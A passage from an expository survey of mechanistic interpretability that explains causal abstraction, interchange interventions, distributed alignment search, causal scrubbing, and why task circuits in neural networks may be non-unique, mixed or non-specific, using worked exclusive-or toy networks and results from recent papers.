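As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, this agreement doesn't tell us where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, requires an alignment between neurons and variables. We divide the neurons into separate groups, one for each variable, and ignore any left over. A function for each group maps the group's activations to a value of its variable. In Network 1, h1 corresponds to C and h2 to B.

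Geiger and colleagues give a larger example, in which a network takes in two pairs of shapes and computes whether the pairs either both match or both fail to match. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. They built a network by hand to implement this algorithm, with four neurons in the first hidden layer for each pair. To map the network to the algorithm, they ignore the second hidden layer, merge each group of four neurons into one variable, and reduce the group's many possible activations to "true" or "false".

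The researcher chooses how much detail to discard. Geiger and colleagues also model bubble sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly comparing neighbouring items and swapping those in the wrong order. If we ignore the individual comparisons, the model records only the list after each pass. If we also ignore the intermediate lists, it records only that an unsorted list goes in and a sorted one comes out, which is true of every correct sorting method. At the coarsest level of detail, the algorithm definition therefore compares only input-output behaviour.

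### Interchange interventions on the exclusive-or networks

Researchers usually test a proposed alignment with an interchange intervention. They run the network on one input, the base, but set the aligned neurons to the values they take on another input, the source. They then do the same to the matching variables in the algorithm and compare the two outputs.

For Network 2, the proposed algorithm has one variable for "x without y" and another for "y without x", and adds them. The table compares this two-case algorithm with count and correct. In both experiments the base is (1, 0). h2 stands for B in count and correct, and for "y without x" in the two-case algorithm.

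| Experiment | Network's output | Count and correct predicts | Two cases predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1, with h2 from (1, 1) | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Network 2, with h2 from (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2 |

In Network 1, h1 stays at 1 and h2 changes from 0 to 1, so the output is 1 − 2 = −1. Count and correct predicts this, because the network now subtracts a correction from a count that didn't need one. The two-case algorithm predicts no change, since "y without x" is false on both inputs. In Network 2, both detectors are now on, so the output is 1 + 1 = 2. Count and correct predicts no change, since neither input has both x and y on.

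Each result fits one algorithm and rules out the other. The wrong algorithm still fails if h2 is matched with its other variable, because the predictions would then be 0 for Network 1 and 1 for Network 2. The experiments can distinguish the algorithms because they put the networks into states that no ordinary input produces. Neither network returns −1 or 2 on any of the four inputs in the table.

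Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of interchange interventions in which the network and the algorithm give the same output. For their handmade shape network, Geiger and colleagues checked every case by computer and found complete agreement. The cases included 531,441 in which both intermediate variables took their values from other inputs.

In a trained network, a variable is often spread over many neurons, so swapping single neurons would miss it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) therefore learns a rotation of the activations. We rotate the hidden state, swap some of the rotated coordinates, rotate back and run the rest of the network. We train the rotation so that the network's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible. When Geiger and colleagues trained a network on the shape task, its weights gave no visible clue to the algorithm, but DAS found a rotation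 under which the two matched. However, DAS searches for the alignment that makes the hypothesis succeed.

### Causal scrubbing and task circuits

Chan and colleagues proposed a related test, causal scrubbing, in 2022. While an interchange intervention usually changes a variable's value and checks for the predicted effect, causal scrubbing makes swaps that should have no effect if the hypothesis is right, and checks that performance does not drop. If a connection is irrelevant under the hypothesis, its value is replaced with its value on a random input. If the connection matters, the replacement comes from a random input on which the algorithm's variable has the same value as on the original input.

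Suppose we wrongly claim that h2 in Network 1 detects "y without x". That condition is false on the input (1, 1), so we may replace h2 with its value on any other input where the condition is false, such as (1, 0). But h2 is 1 on the first input and 0 on the second, so the replacement changes the output from 0 to 2 and the claim fails. The correct claim, that h2 detects "both", passes because h2 has the same value on every input where "both" is false.

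Geiger and colleagues note that causal scrubbing uses the algorithm only to choose replacement inputs and never intervenes on the algorithm itself. As a result, hypotheses that draw too many distinctions pass more easily. If we claim that a neuron carries the entire input, the only permitted replacement is the original input, so nothing can change and that part of the claim can't fail the test.

The search for task circuits is also a special case of causal abstraction. Its high-level model has three variables: the input, the output, and a switch Z that records whether we have ablated everything outside the circuit. The output is whatever the whole network produces when Z is 0, and the behaviour the circuit should preserve when Z is 1. A circuit preserves the behaviour perfectly if and only if this model is an abstraction of the network.

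None of these variables stands for a step in the computation. The faithfulness of the indirect-object circuit is evidence that its heads produce most of the model's behavior on the task, but not that they do so by finding the repeated name and removing it. Wang and colleagues supported that claim with separate patching experiments that tested what the heads pass to one another.

### Comparing networks without writing down the algorithm

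For many behaviours, nobody has a plausible algorithm to propose. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva suggest that we may still be able to tell whether two networks share an algorithm, which they call interpretive equivalence. A network implements an interpretation if the interpretation correctly describes it under some permitted alignment. Two interpretations are equivalent if the same networks implement both.

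For an approximate version, Sun and Toneva measure the distance between the two sets of implementations:

d_interp(A₁, A₂) = d_H(implementations of A₁, implementations of A₂)

Here d_H is the Hausdorff distance. For each implementation in either set, we measure the distance to the nearest one in the other set, and d_H is the largest of these distances. The interpretations are approximately equivalent if d_H is below a chosen threshold ε.

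We can't list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva sample some. They take a network and alter components outside its circuit for the task, which should leave the algorithm alone. They then ask whether the network is more similar to its own altered version than to the other network. Their measure of similarity is how well a linear function can convert one network's activations into the other's. If the networks share an algorithm, the altered version should be the closer one only about half the time. The resulting score, called congruity, is:

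congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

where n is the number of rounds, each with one comparison from each network's side, and s is the number of comparisons in which a network's own altered version is closer. If that happens in 100 of 200 comparisons, congruity is 1. If it happens in 120, congruity is 0.8, and if it happens in all 200, congruity is 0.

In the first experiment, Sun and Toneva used transformers whose algorithms they already knew. They wrote six programs for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two rely on counting. Sun and Toneva converted each program into a transformer and made 100 variants of it, all at least 96 per cent accurate. Congruity was high between variants of the same program. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the score also reflected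 broad similarities between algorithms.

The second experiment compared two model families, GPT-2 and Pythia, on the indirect-object task. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 between them. Earlier circuit studies had likewise found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models of all sizes. However, two Pythia models were unexpectedly congruent with GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could only guess why.

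Sun and Toneva also compared two tasks in GPT-2, predicting the next token and naming a word's part of speech. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens. It was higher for sentence-ending punctuation and for closing brackets and quotation marks, which depend mostly on grammar. For articles and prepositions, it was no different from the overall figure. These results fit what they expected, but the right answer for these tasks is unknown, so this is much weaker evidence than the first experiment.

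The method avoids writing down an algorithm, but it still needs a circuit, because we have to know which components we can safely alter. Sun and Toneva also prove limits on what similar activations can tell us:

d_interp ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + d_repr + error terms

where d_repr is the difference between the two networks' activations, and each κ is the greatest distance between two implementations of the same interpretation. A vague interpretation has very different implementations, so its κ is large and a small d_repr guarantees little. In the extreme case, if we permit every possible alignment, the definition itself stops telling interpretations apart.

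### The objection from unrestricted maps

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show how serious this problem is for causal abstraction. DAS uses a rotation, but nothing in the basic definition requires one. Sutter and colleagues prove that if we allow any reversible map, however complicated, we can match any algorithm for a task to any network that satisfies five conditions:

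- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Roughly, if every input produces a distinct state, the map can match each state to the values the algorithm's variables should have for that input. After a swap, it can use any state that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. The network would then pass every interchange test, whatever procedure it normally follows.

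The two exclusive-or networks avoid this problem because their hidden layers lose information. Network 1 has the same hidden values on (0, 1) and (1, 0), so no map can recover which input was on, which the two-case algorithm requires. Network 2 has the same hidden values on (0, 0) and (1, 1), so no map can recover the count. We can't rely on this loss of information in language models, because Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly keep all inputs distinct, if we ignore numerical rounding.

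Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. On a numerical version of the shape task, linear maps matched the algorithm well in the early layers of a small network and poorly in the third, which suggested where the network stored the results of its comparisons. This difference disappeared with nonlinear maps, which even reached over 80 per cent interchange accuracy on networks with random weights. For an algorithm that copies the first object, however, accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent, which they attribute to the limited capacity of their maps.

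In the tests on language models, the proposed algorithm for the indirect-object task had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. Nonlinear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to Pythia models with random weights. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect interchange accuracy throughout training. High interchange accuracy in this setting is therefore not evidence that the network carries out the algorithm.

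### Restricting the map

One reply is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues accept that their result doesn't apply to these, and in the 410-million-parameter model the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own ability. The restriction makes sense if networks represent features as directions, but growing evidence suggests that they represent some features nonlinearly, and a linear map could miss an algorithm that uses those. Geiger and colleagues deliberately allowed nonlinear maps for this reason. Sutter and colleagues therefore see a dilemma, because linear maps may be too weak, unrestricted maps prove nothing, and there is no principled way to choose a point in between.

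Another reply is to test the map on new cases. The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data, and Sutter and colleagues compare it to extreme overfitting. When they used different names for training and testing, the nonlinear map for the indirect-object task failed on the new names. This looks like a good way to catch a map that has memorised answers, but it isn't a complete solution, because in the main experiments the maps worked on test examples they hadn't seen in training.

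Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect this problem to an older debate in philosophy about when a physical system carries out a computation. An early answer was that some mapping must pair the system's states with those of the computation, so that both change in step. A series of "triviality arguments" persuaded many philosophers that this condition was too easy to satisfy. David Chalmers responded by requiring the system's parts to have the same causal relationships as the parts of the computation. Causal abstraction makes that requirement precise, but we still have to decide which mappings to allow. Geiger, Harding and Icard think looking at generalisation and prediction is the best way to make progress on this question.

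Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a linear map can combine two unrelated directions in a network, one that distinguishes the inputs and another that affects the output. Its thought experiment adds a neuron to a copy of a language model. The neuron records whether a sentence's subject is masculine or feminine, but has no outgoing connections. A map that combines this neuron with the direction controlling singular and plural verbs could make it seem that the model uses gender to choose between "is" and "are". The paper also reports that DAS, with linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations, found such "parasite features" in real models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

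We can build a similar case from Network 1. Add a third hidden neuron, h3 = x, and give it an outgoing weight of zero. The network still counts and corrects, exactly as before. Now apply this reversible linear map to the hidden layer:

- p = h3 − h2
- q = h1 − h2 − h3
- r = h2

On the four inputs, p is 1 only for "x without y" and q is 1 only for "y without x". The output, h1 − 2h2, equals p + q. So if we run the network on (0, 1) and swap in the value of p from (1, 0), both p and q are 1. Converting back gives h1 = 2, h2 = 0 and h3 = 1, and the network returns 2, as the two-case algorithm predicts. Every other swap of p or q also gives the predicted output. Adding an idle neuron therefore lets the network pass all the interchange tests for an algorithm that no map could match to it before.

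The mistake is easy to find in this example because the weights show that h3 has no influence on the output, and ablating it changes nothing. Directions in a trained language model rarely have no effect at all, and the *Parasite Features* paper relies on an informal idea of when two directions operate independently. A researcher who has found a good linear match therefore still needs other evidence, such as the weights, that the network connects the two directions.

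## Does a task pick out a single circuit?

Researchers write about "the indirect-object circuit" and "the induction circuit" as though each task had exactly one. Hanna and colleagues' definition of a task circuit, as the smallest subgraph that behaves as the whole model does, also implies that there is only one. If several subgraphs fit the definition equally well, naming the task doesn't specify which one we mean. Statisticians call such a problem non-identifiable, because no amount of the same kind of data would single out one answer.

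The two exclusive-or networks can illustrate the problem, because one network can contain both. Suppose we put their hidden neurons side by side, rename Network 2's neurons h3 and h4, and average the two outputs:

output = ½(h1 − 2h2) + ½(h3 + h4)

We count any output above 0.4 as an answer of 1. With four hidden neurons, there are 16 sets we could keep while setting the other neurons to zero. Here are five of them:

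| Neurons kept | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | All answers right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| h1, h2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| h3, h4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| h2, h3, h4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | Yes |
| h1, h3, h4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |

Six of the 16 sets get every answer right. Two of these, {h1, h2} and {h3, h4}, make mistakes if either neuron is removed. They are the same size, share no neurons and follow different algorithms, so "the exclusive-or circuit" of this network could mean either. But if we require a circuit to reproduce the network's exact output, not just its answer, only the full set qualifies. Whether the circuit is unique therefore depends on how we score circuits as well as on the task.

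### Trying every circuit in a small network

Méloux and colleagues (2025) carried out this kind of count on trained networks. They trained small networks on Boolean functions, which take and return only "true" or "false", and looked for explanations in the form of a sequence of logic gates. The networks were small enough for them to try every candidate. They used two strategies:

- **Where, then what:** find a subgraph that reproduces the behaviour, then work out which logic gates it implements.
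- **What, then where:** propose an algorithm, then look for a part of the network that matches it under interchange interventions.

Neither strategy gave a unique answer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. The team found several circuits with no errors, several interpretations of each circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network. The number of valid explanations rose dramatically with the size of the network. This is a problem for the algorithm definition as well as the task definition, because asking for an algorithm does not single out one circuit.

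*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* investigates when these ties arise, again in small networks trained on Boolean tasks. Wider hidden layers led to many more equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly associated with uniqueness. This result may not apply to the weight-sparse language models that Gao and colleagues trained, which are much larger and sparse in a different way, but it is a reason not to assume that a sparse model has only one circuit for each task.

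In a 2026 series of forum posts, a researcher writing as "unruly abstractions" tried to identify a single circuit in a network that computes exclusive-or with two hidden layers of two neurons each. Several sets of neurons, none contained in another, got every answer right by themselves. Choosing the subcircuit with the fewest edges didn't identify one, because different graphs had equally few. Adding noise to the inputs or using inputs far outside the normal range didn't identify one either.

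*Poking and Editing the Circuits* changed a neuron's activation in both the full network and a candidate subcircuit and compared the effects. One of the two leading candidates followed the full network slightly more closely. But for every candidate, giving extreme values to neurons outside the subcircuit changed the output, so the excluded neurons were still relevant.

*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* describes a further test, which swaps either the subcircuit or the rest of the network between two inputs. Only swapping the rest of the network distinguished the candidates, and one set of neurons scored highest. But the leading ways of connecting those neurons all had the same score. This is only one toy network, with four hidden neurons and a known task, so researchers should not expect the choice to be easier in a language model.

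Trying every circuit also soon becomes impossible, because each extra component doubles the number of possible sets. Twelve components give 4,096 sets, and 14 give 16,384. GPT-2 small has so many edges that the number of possible subgraphs has nearly 10,000 digits. ACDC and the attribution methods use shortcuts to search this space and return one subgraph, but they don't show how many others would have passed.

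### Alternative circuits in language models

Exhaustive search is still possible for a small group of neurons within a language model. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports such a search in a pilot study of three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. One of the questions was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, but the model first has to identify the main character, Simba.

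For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" In 28 of 32 cases, this made the model rank the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", above the correct one. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. For the Lion King question, four neurons were enough to change the ranking in one model, seven in another and eight in the third.

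In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This was more common when the model had a weak preference for the correct answer (13 of 15 cases) than when it had a strong one (4 of 13), though Yavuz chose the cutoff between weak and strong after seeing some of the data. A weak preference is easier to overturn, so many small groups can do it. The experiment tests which neurons can change an answer, and these may differ from the neurons that normally produce it. The results therefore show that a group of neurons can change the answer without being the only group that can, but they don't establish that the task has several complete circuits.

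According to Yavuz, Chen and colleagues (2026) found sparse, faithful circuits with different structures for the same task in large language models. In one very sparse circuit, no single edge was indispensable.

Makou and colleagues tested whether such differences in structure mean that the model is doing something different. They used a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and has to predict D. They kept the task the same but varied the words, using four frequency bands from rare to common and a mixture, for five conditions in total. With ACDC, they extracted three circuits per condition in each of five Pythia models, 75 in all.

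The circuits differed between bands, and those for rarer words were consistently larger. It would be natural to conclude that the models copy rare words by a different mechanism, but further tests gave no reliable evidence of this:

- Edges that appeared only in the circuit for one band also helped with words from the other bands.
- The edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest.
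- Activations could be swapped between rare and common words without disrupting the copying.

Repeating the search within one band also gave different circuits that worked equally well. Makou and colleagues suggest that several edges are interchangeable and that ACDC, which removes one edge at a time, keeps some and discards others. Small differences in the data can change which ones it keeps. In the combined exclusive-or network, for example, the resulting circuit depends on the order of removal. A search that tries to remove h3 and h4 first ends with {h1, h2}, while one that starts with h1 ends with {h3, h4}.

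This negative result could also mean the tests were too weak to detect a real difference. To check, the team trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. Direct ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the same tests detected the difference. The main result is still limited because the team kept or removed each edge at every position in the text and treated whole attention heads and MLPs as nodes. Rare words could therefore have a separate mechanism at particular positions or inside a shared component.

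### One dataset, several mechanisms

Makou and colleagues found many circuits for what appears to be one mechanism, but a single circuit can also contain several mechanisms. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) point out that a task is a human concept, represented in the search only by a dataset. The usual methods score every edge on each example and average the scores over the dataset. Averaging assumes that the model handles all the examples in the same way, and no later step checks this.

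To see what happens when it is false, they mixed two tasks on purpose. One was addition, with prompts such as "10 + 50 =". The other was entity binding, in which the prompt lists several objects and the box each one is in, and the model has to name the object in a particular box. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they kept the top 5 per cent of edges and measured faithfulness on each task:

| Data used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
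|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

A negative score means the circuit did worse than a model with every component corrupted. Neither single-task circuit works well on the other task, but on each task the mixed circuit is at least as faithful as the circuit for that task. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28 per cent were in both single-task circuits, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit, 55 per cent only in the entity-binding circuit and 2 per cent in neither. The mixed circuit therefore looks like two circuits joined together, which cannot be inferred from its high faithfulness alone.

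The more important question is whether a single task can contain a mixture like that of addition and entity binding, since nobody would mix those two by accident. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four standard tasks by changing the wording, the complexity or the kind of item involved, such as by mentioning three people instead of two in an indirect-object sentence. Across 136 pairs of variants in three models, they tested whether each variant's circuit was faithful on the other. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7.

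The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are the best evidence that a task can involve different mechanisms. When only one circuit transfers, one mechanism may include the other, or the two may partly overlap. Edge overlap predicted transfer poorly. The median overlap (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit) was 0.45 when neither circuit transferred and 0.54 when both did.

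These results don't contradict those of Makou and colleagues, who changed only how common the words were. Changing the grammar or the number of items is more likely to require different processing. Makou and colleagues also cite Franco and colleagues (2026), who found that circuits for individual prompts in the indirect-object task fell into families according to the sentence template. Wang and colleagues used 15 templates, so their circuit may be an average over several related circuits.

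To separate the mechanisms, Rai and colleagues add a step before the search:

1. Score every edge on each example, but don't average the scores.
2. Group the examples whose scores follow similar patterns.
3. Find a circuit for each group with any existing method.

They report that this produced groups whose circuits had distinct patterns of faithfulness, without using labels for which variant each example came from. They treat the groups as hypotheses about mechanisms, which is sensible because the edge scores are approximate. The boundaries between groups may also be artificial. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for retrieving the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that position but only 0.27 on the eighth. The overlap in edges between circuits for different positions fell steadily with the distance between the positions, so there is no obvious point at which one mechanism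 stops and another begins.

### The choice of ablation and threshold

Even with a fixed dataset, researchers have to decide how to remove the rest of the model. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, a forum summary of work that Miller and colleagues published in 2024, lists six ways ablation experiments often differ. Miller and colleagues retested three published circuits and found that these details strongly affected the measured faithfulness. The indirect-object circuit and a circuit for completing Python documentation were much less faithful than the original papers reported.

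The forum post argues that the choice of ablation determines the task. If researchers set everything outside the indirect-object circuit to zero, the circuit must determine both that a name comes next and which name. If they use averages over similar sentences, those averages already contain the information that a name comes next, and the circuit only has to determine which one. Averages over ordinary web text wouldn't contain that information, so "mean ablation" is ambiguous unless researchers specify which texts they averaged over.

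The choice of ablation also matters in the combined exclusive-or network. With mean ablation instead of zero ablation, five sets of neurons get every answer right instead of six, because {h2, h3, h4} no longer does. On the input (0, 0), these three neurons contribute nothing, but the average value of h1 contributes 0.5, which is above the cut-off of 0.4. The smaller set {h3, h4} still passes because the average value of h2 subtracts 0.25. Adding a neuron to a successful circuit can therefore make it fail.

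Yavuz tested a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, on choosing a country's capital from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27 per cent, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also made almost no difference. The activations were nearly the same for every question, so the neurons seem to supply a roughly constant signal that the model needs, rather than information about a particular country. They belong in the circuit if it must include everything the answer depends on, but not if it is limited to what distinguishes one question from another.

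Researchers must also choose which connections to keep. Many studies keep every outgoing connection from each component in the circuit, even those the search rejected. Makou and colleagues found that this could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. It also hid the differences between circuits, because the extra connections made up for whatever each one lacked.

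In the same study, moving ACDC's threshold up or down one step changed the size of the circuits by a factor of two or three, but changed how well they transferred by at most 5.5 percentage points. The number of edges in a published circuit therefore partly depends on the threshold the researchers chose. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) defines circuit size as the size of the smallest set of components whose success rate in interchange interventions is above a threshold τ. With τ fixed at 0.9, circuit size still varied among 30 small networks that all performed the same task perfectly. Ten needed two hidden units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

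Common standards help with part of this. *MIB* fixes the datasets, corrupted inputs and scores, so two search methods at least have the same target. But the agreed ablation may still be wrong for some questions.

### Statistical tests and stability

If too many circuits pass loose tests, an obvious response is to make the tests stricter. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi and colleagues, 2024) sets out idealised criteria similar to the faithfulness, completeness and minimality tests of Wang and colleagues, and turns them into statistical tests. Researchers can then test whether to reject a stated hypothesis, instead of judging whether a score of, say, 0.85 is good enough.

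Makou and colleagues cite this work as evidence that many published circuits fail strict tests of both sufficiency and necessity. They also cite uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), who found that the indirect-object circuit fails systematically on some ordinary inputs, a failure that an average score can hide. Stricter tests may therefore rule out every circuit found so far.

Another response is to measure how much the circuits vary. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing a few examples with others that have the same meaning can produce a substantially different circuit, and looks for ways to guarantee stability when the dataset changes. Sun (2025), whose work Makou and colleagues summarise, treats stability as a property of the model and found that models whose circuits stay similar across inputs tend to generalise better. If so, variation between circuits comes partly from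 the model and not just from noise in the search. However, Sun didn't test whether the circuits that differed also did different things.

Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping only the edges that appear in most runs. This is a practical way to filter out edges kept by chance, but a stable result may still be only one of several possible circuits. For example, a search of the combined exclusive-or network that always tries to remove h3 and h4 first will return {h1, h2} every time.

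### Real redundancy or weak tests?

One reply to this evidence is that networks really are redundant, so finding several circuits describes them correctly, and a redundant model has no single circuit to find. When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers in the indirect-object task, other heads copied the correct name. Makou and colleagues also cite work on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in which several pathways wrote the same answer at once, each using a different part of the text.

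Redundancy also makes circuits harder to find. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that experiments which change one thing at a time will systematically miss causes that duplicate each other. What such an experiment finds depends on whether researchers damage a working run or repair a damaged one:

| How two parts produce the answer | Damage one part of a working run | Repair one part of a damaged run |
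|---|---|---|
| Either part is enough | No change | The answer returns |
| Both parts are needed | The answer is lost | No change |

ACDC tests parts of a network by corrupting them in a working run. If either of two parts is enough for the task, ACDC can remove whichever it tests first, and the other then looks essential. Also testing which parts restore the behavior in a corrupted run would show that the two are alternatives.

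The other reply is that the tests are too weak, and that better ones would single out one circuit. In the combined exclusive-or network, the completeness test does single out one. The set {h1, h2} fails because, when we remove both neurons, the full network still gets every answer right but the circuit doesn't. The other sets of fewer than four neurons fail for similar reasons, so only the full set passes. The task now has a single circuit, but that circuit contains two algorithms, much like the mixed circuits that Rai and colleagues found. In a redundant network, we therefore have to choose whether to count each mechanism as its own circuit or group them all into one.

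Researchers can test whether two rival circuits are really redundant by removing one of them from the intact model. If the model can still do the task, the redundancy is real. If removing either circuit makes it fail, the two probably share something essential, and the differences between them may come from the search that found them. The copying task looks more like the second case, because accuracy fell to zero in every model when Makou and colleagues removed the edges that ACDC had selected in their initial tests.

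This test can mislead when other components take over only after the damage, as some of the backup name movers did, so researchers also need to check whether the surviving components were already contributing in the undamaged model. To find out whether two proposed circuits carry out the same computation, researchers can test each circuit on the inputs used to find the other and swap activations between those inputs.

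## Are task circuits specific to their tasks?

The name "indirect-object circuit" suggests that the circuit is specific to the task of identifying indirect objects. If it is, removing it should impair that task and have little effect on others. A faithfulness score can't show this, because it measures only whether the circuit is sufficient for its own task.

The first exclusive-or network can show how a faithful circuit may fail to be specific. Its hidden neurons are a count, h1, and a "both" detector, h2. Suppose we give it three outputs instead of one:

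- exclusive-or = h1 − 2h2
- "or" = h1 − h2
- "and" = h2

The table gives each output on the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), in that order, when we set one neuron to zero.

| Neuron removed | Exclusive-or | "Or" | "And" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| h1 | 0, 0, 0, −2 | 0, 0, 0, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| h2 | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Exclusive-or and "or" both need h1 and h2, so they have the same circuit. The circuit for "and" is h2 alone. It can't compute either of the other functions, but removing it breaks them both.

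### Measuring consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran this kind of removal test on five language models with between 2.6 and 4 billion parameters. Two of the models are instruction-tuned versions of two others, so the sample is less varied than five unrelated models would be. They used six tasks: two-digit addition, evaluating Boolean expressions such as "true and (false or true)", the indirect-object task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a short passage, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of school science questions.

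They looked for circuits at two levels of detail, one with attention heads and whole MLPs as nodes and the other with individual MLP neurons. They scored the nodes with EAP-IG and another gradient method, relevance patching (RelP), which treats the attention patterns and some other quantities as constants when computing gradients.

For each example, Li and Subramani listed the highest-scoring 10 per cent of nodes. The task circuit consists of the nodes that appear in at least half of these lists. They call a circuit consistent if it captures most of what each example uses, and measure this as reuse:

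reuse = number of nodes in the task circuit / number of nodes in one example's list

For example, Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLPs, so each list contains about 24 components. If 21 components appear in at least half the lists, reuse is 21/24, or 87.5%.

To measure specificity, they compared the effects of removing different circuits on the same task:

specificity gap = drop in accuracy from removing the task's own circuit − average drop from removing the other tasks' circuits

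Both drops are measured on the same task, so a task doesn't look specific just because it is easy to disrupt. In the three-output network, removing the exclusive-or circuit sets every output to zero. Zero is the correct exclusive-or output for two of the four inputs, so accuracy on exclusive-or drops by 50 percentage points. Removing the "or" circuit has the same effect, and removing the "and" circuit causes a drop of 25 points. The average drop from removing these other two circuits is 37.5 points, so the gap is 50 − 37.5 = 12.5 points.

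### Heads and MLPs

Under EAP-IG, circuits of heads and MLPs were highly consistent, with a median reuse of 88.6 per cent. But they were hardly specific to their tasks, since removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit.

| Nodes | Method | Average gap, zero ablation | Average gap, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 1.6 |
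| Heads and MLPs | RelP | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons | RelP | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Hanna and colleagues point out that setting activations to zero can put a model into states it never normally enters, so a drop in performance need not mean that the missing part was important. Replacing the activations with averages, as in the second column of gaps, is less disruptive, and it left the overall pattern unchanged.

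A more serious worry is the size of the nodes. In the Gemma models, EAP-IG filled the 24-node circuits almost entirely with MLPs, so each circuit included most of the model's 26 MLPs. Removing that many will probably break any task, as removing all of them did for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. We therefore learn very little about Boolean logic or indirect objects from the fact that their Gemma circuits were identical.

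Still, the lack of specificity isn't confined to Gemma. In the Llama and Qwen models, heads made up at least half of each circuit, and the circuits for two different tasks shared, on average, a little under half of their combined components. The gaps were just as small, between −0.6 and 2.7 points. Li and Subramani also removed only the components in one task's circuit but not in another's. For most tasks, this harmed the other tasks about as much as the task in question, or more. The exception was addition, which lost 95 per cent of its accuracy while the other tasks lost 25 per cent.

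The larger RelP gap comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it was 13.1 and 13.7 points. In the other three models, it was between −1.0 and 1.1 points. RelP's circuits of heads and MLPs also scored much lower on necessity than EAP-IG's, averaging 0.11 against 0.56. The gap can't be large if a task hardly needs its own circuit, so these small gaps are weaker evidence that different tasks need the same parts.

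For the same task, the circuits found by EAP-IG and RelP had a component overlap of only 0.23 (1 would mean identical circuits). Circuits found by a single method for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56 for EAP-IG and about 0.38 for RelP. Changing the method therefore altered the circuit more than changing the task did. This is a problem for defining a circuit by its task, though EAP-IG's tendency to select MLPs partly explains the result.

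### Neurons and features

Neuron circuits had the opposite problem. Removing a task's own circuit usually did far more damage than removing another task's, and circuits for different tasks shared almost no neurons, except for the two halves of ARC. But median reuse was only 3.9 per cent. Most of the neurons that mattered for one example did not matter for most of the others. Some tasks may involve several mechanisms, which would lower reuse.

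The indirect-object task didn't fit this pattern, because removing its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. This is less surprising given that circuits made only of MLP neurons leave out attention heads, which accounted for most of the identifiable computation in GPT-2 small.

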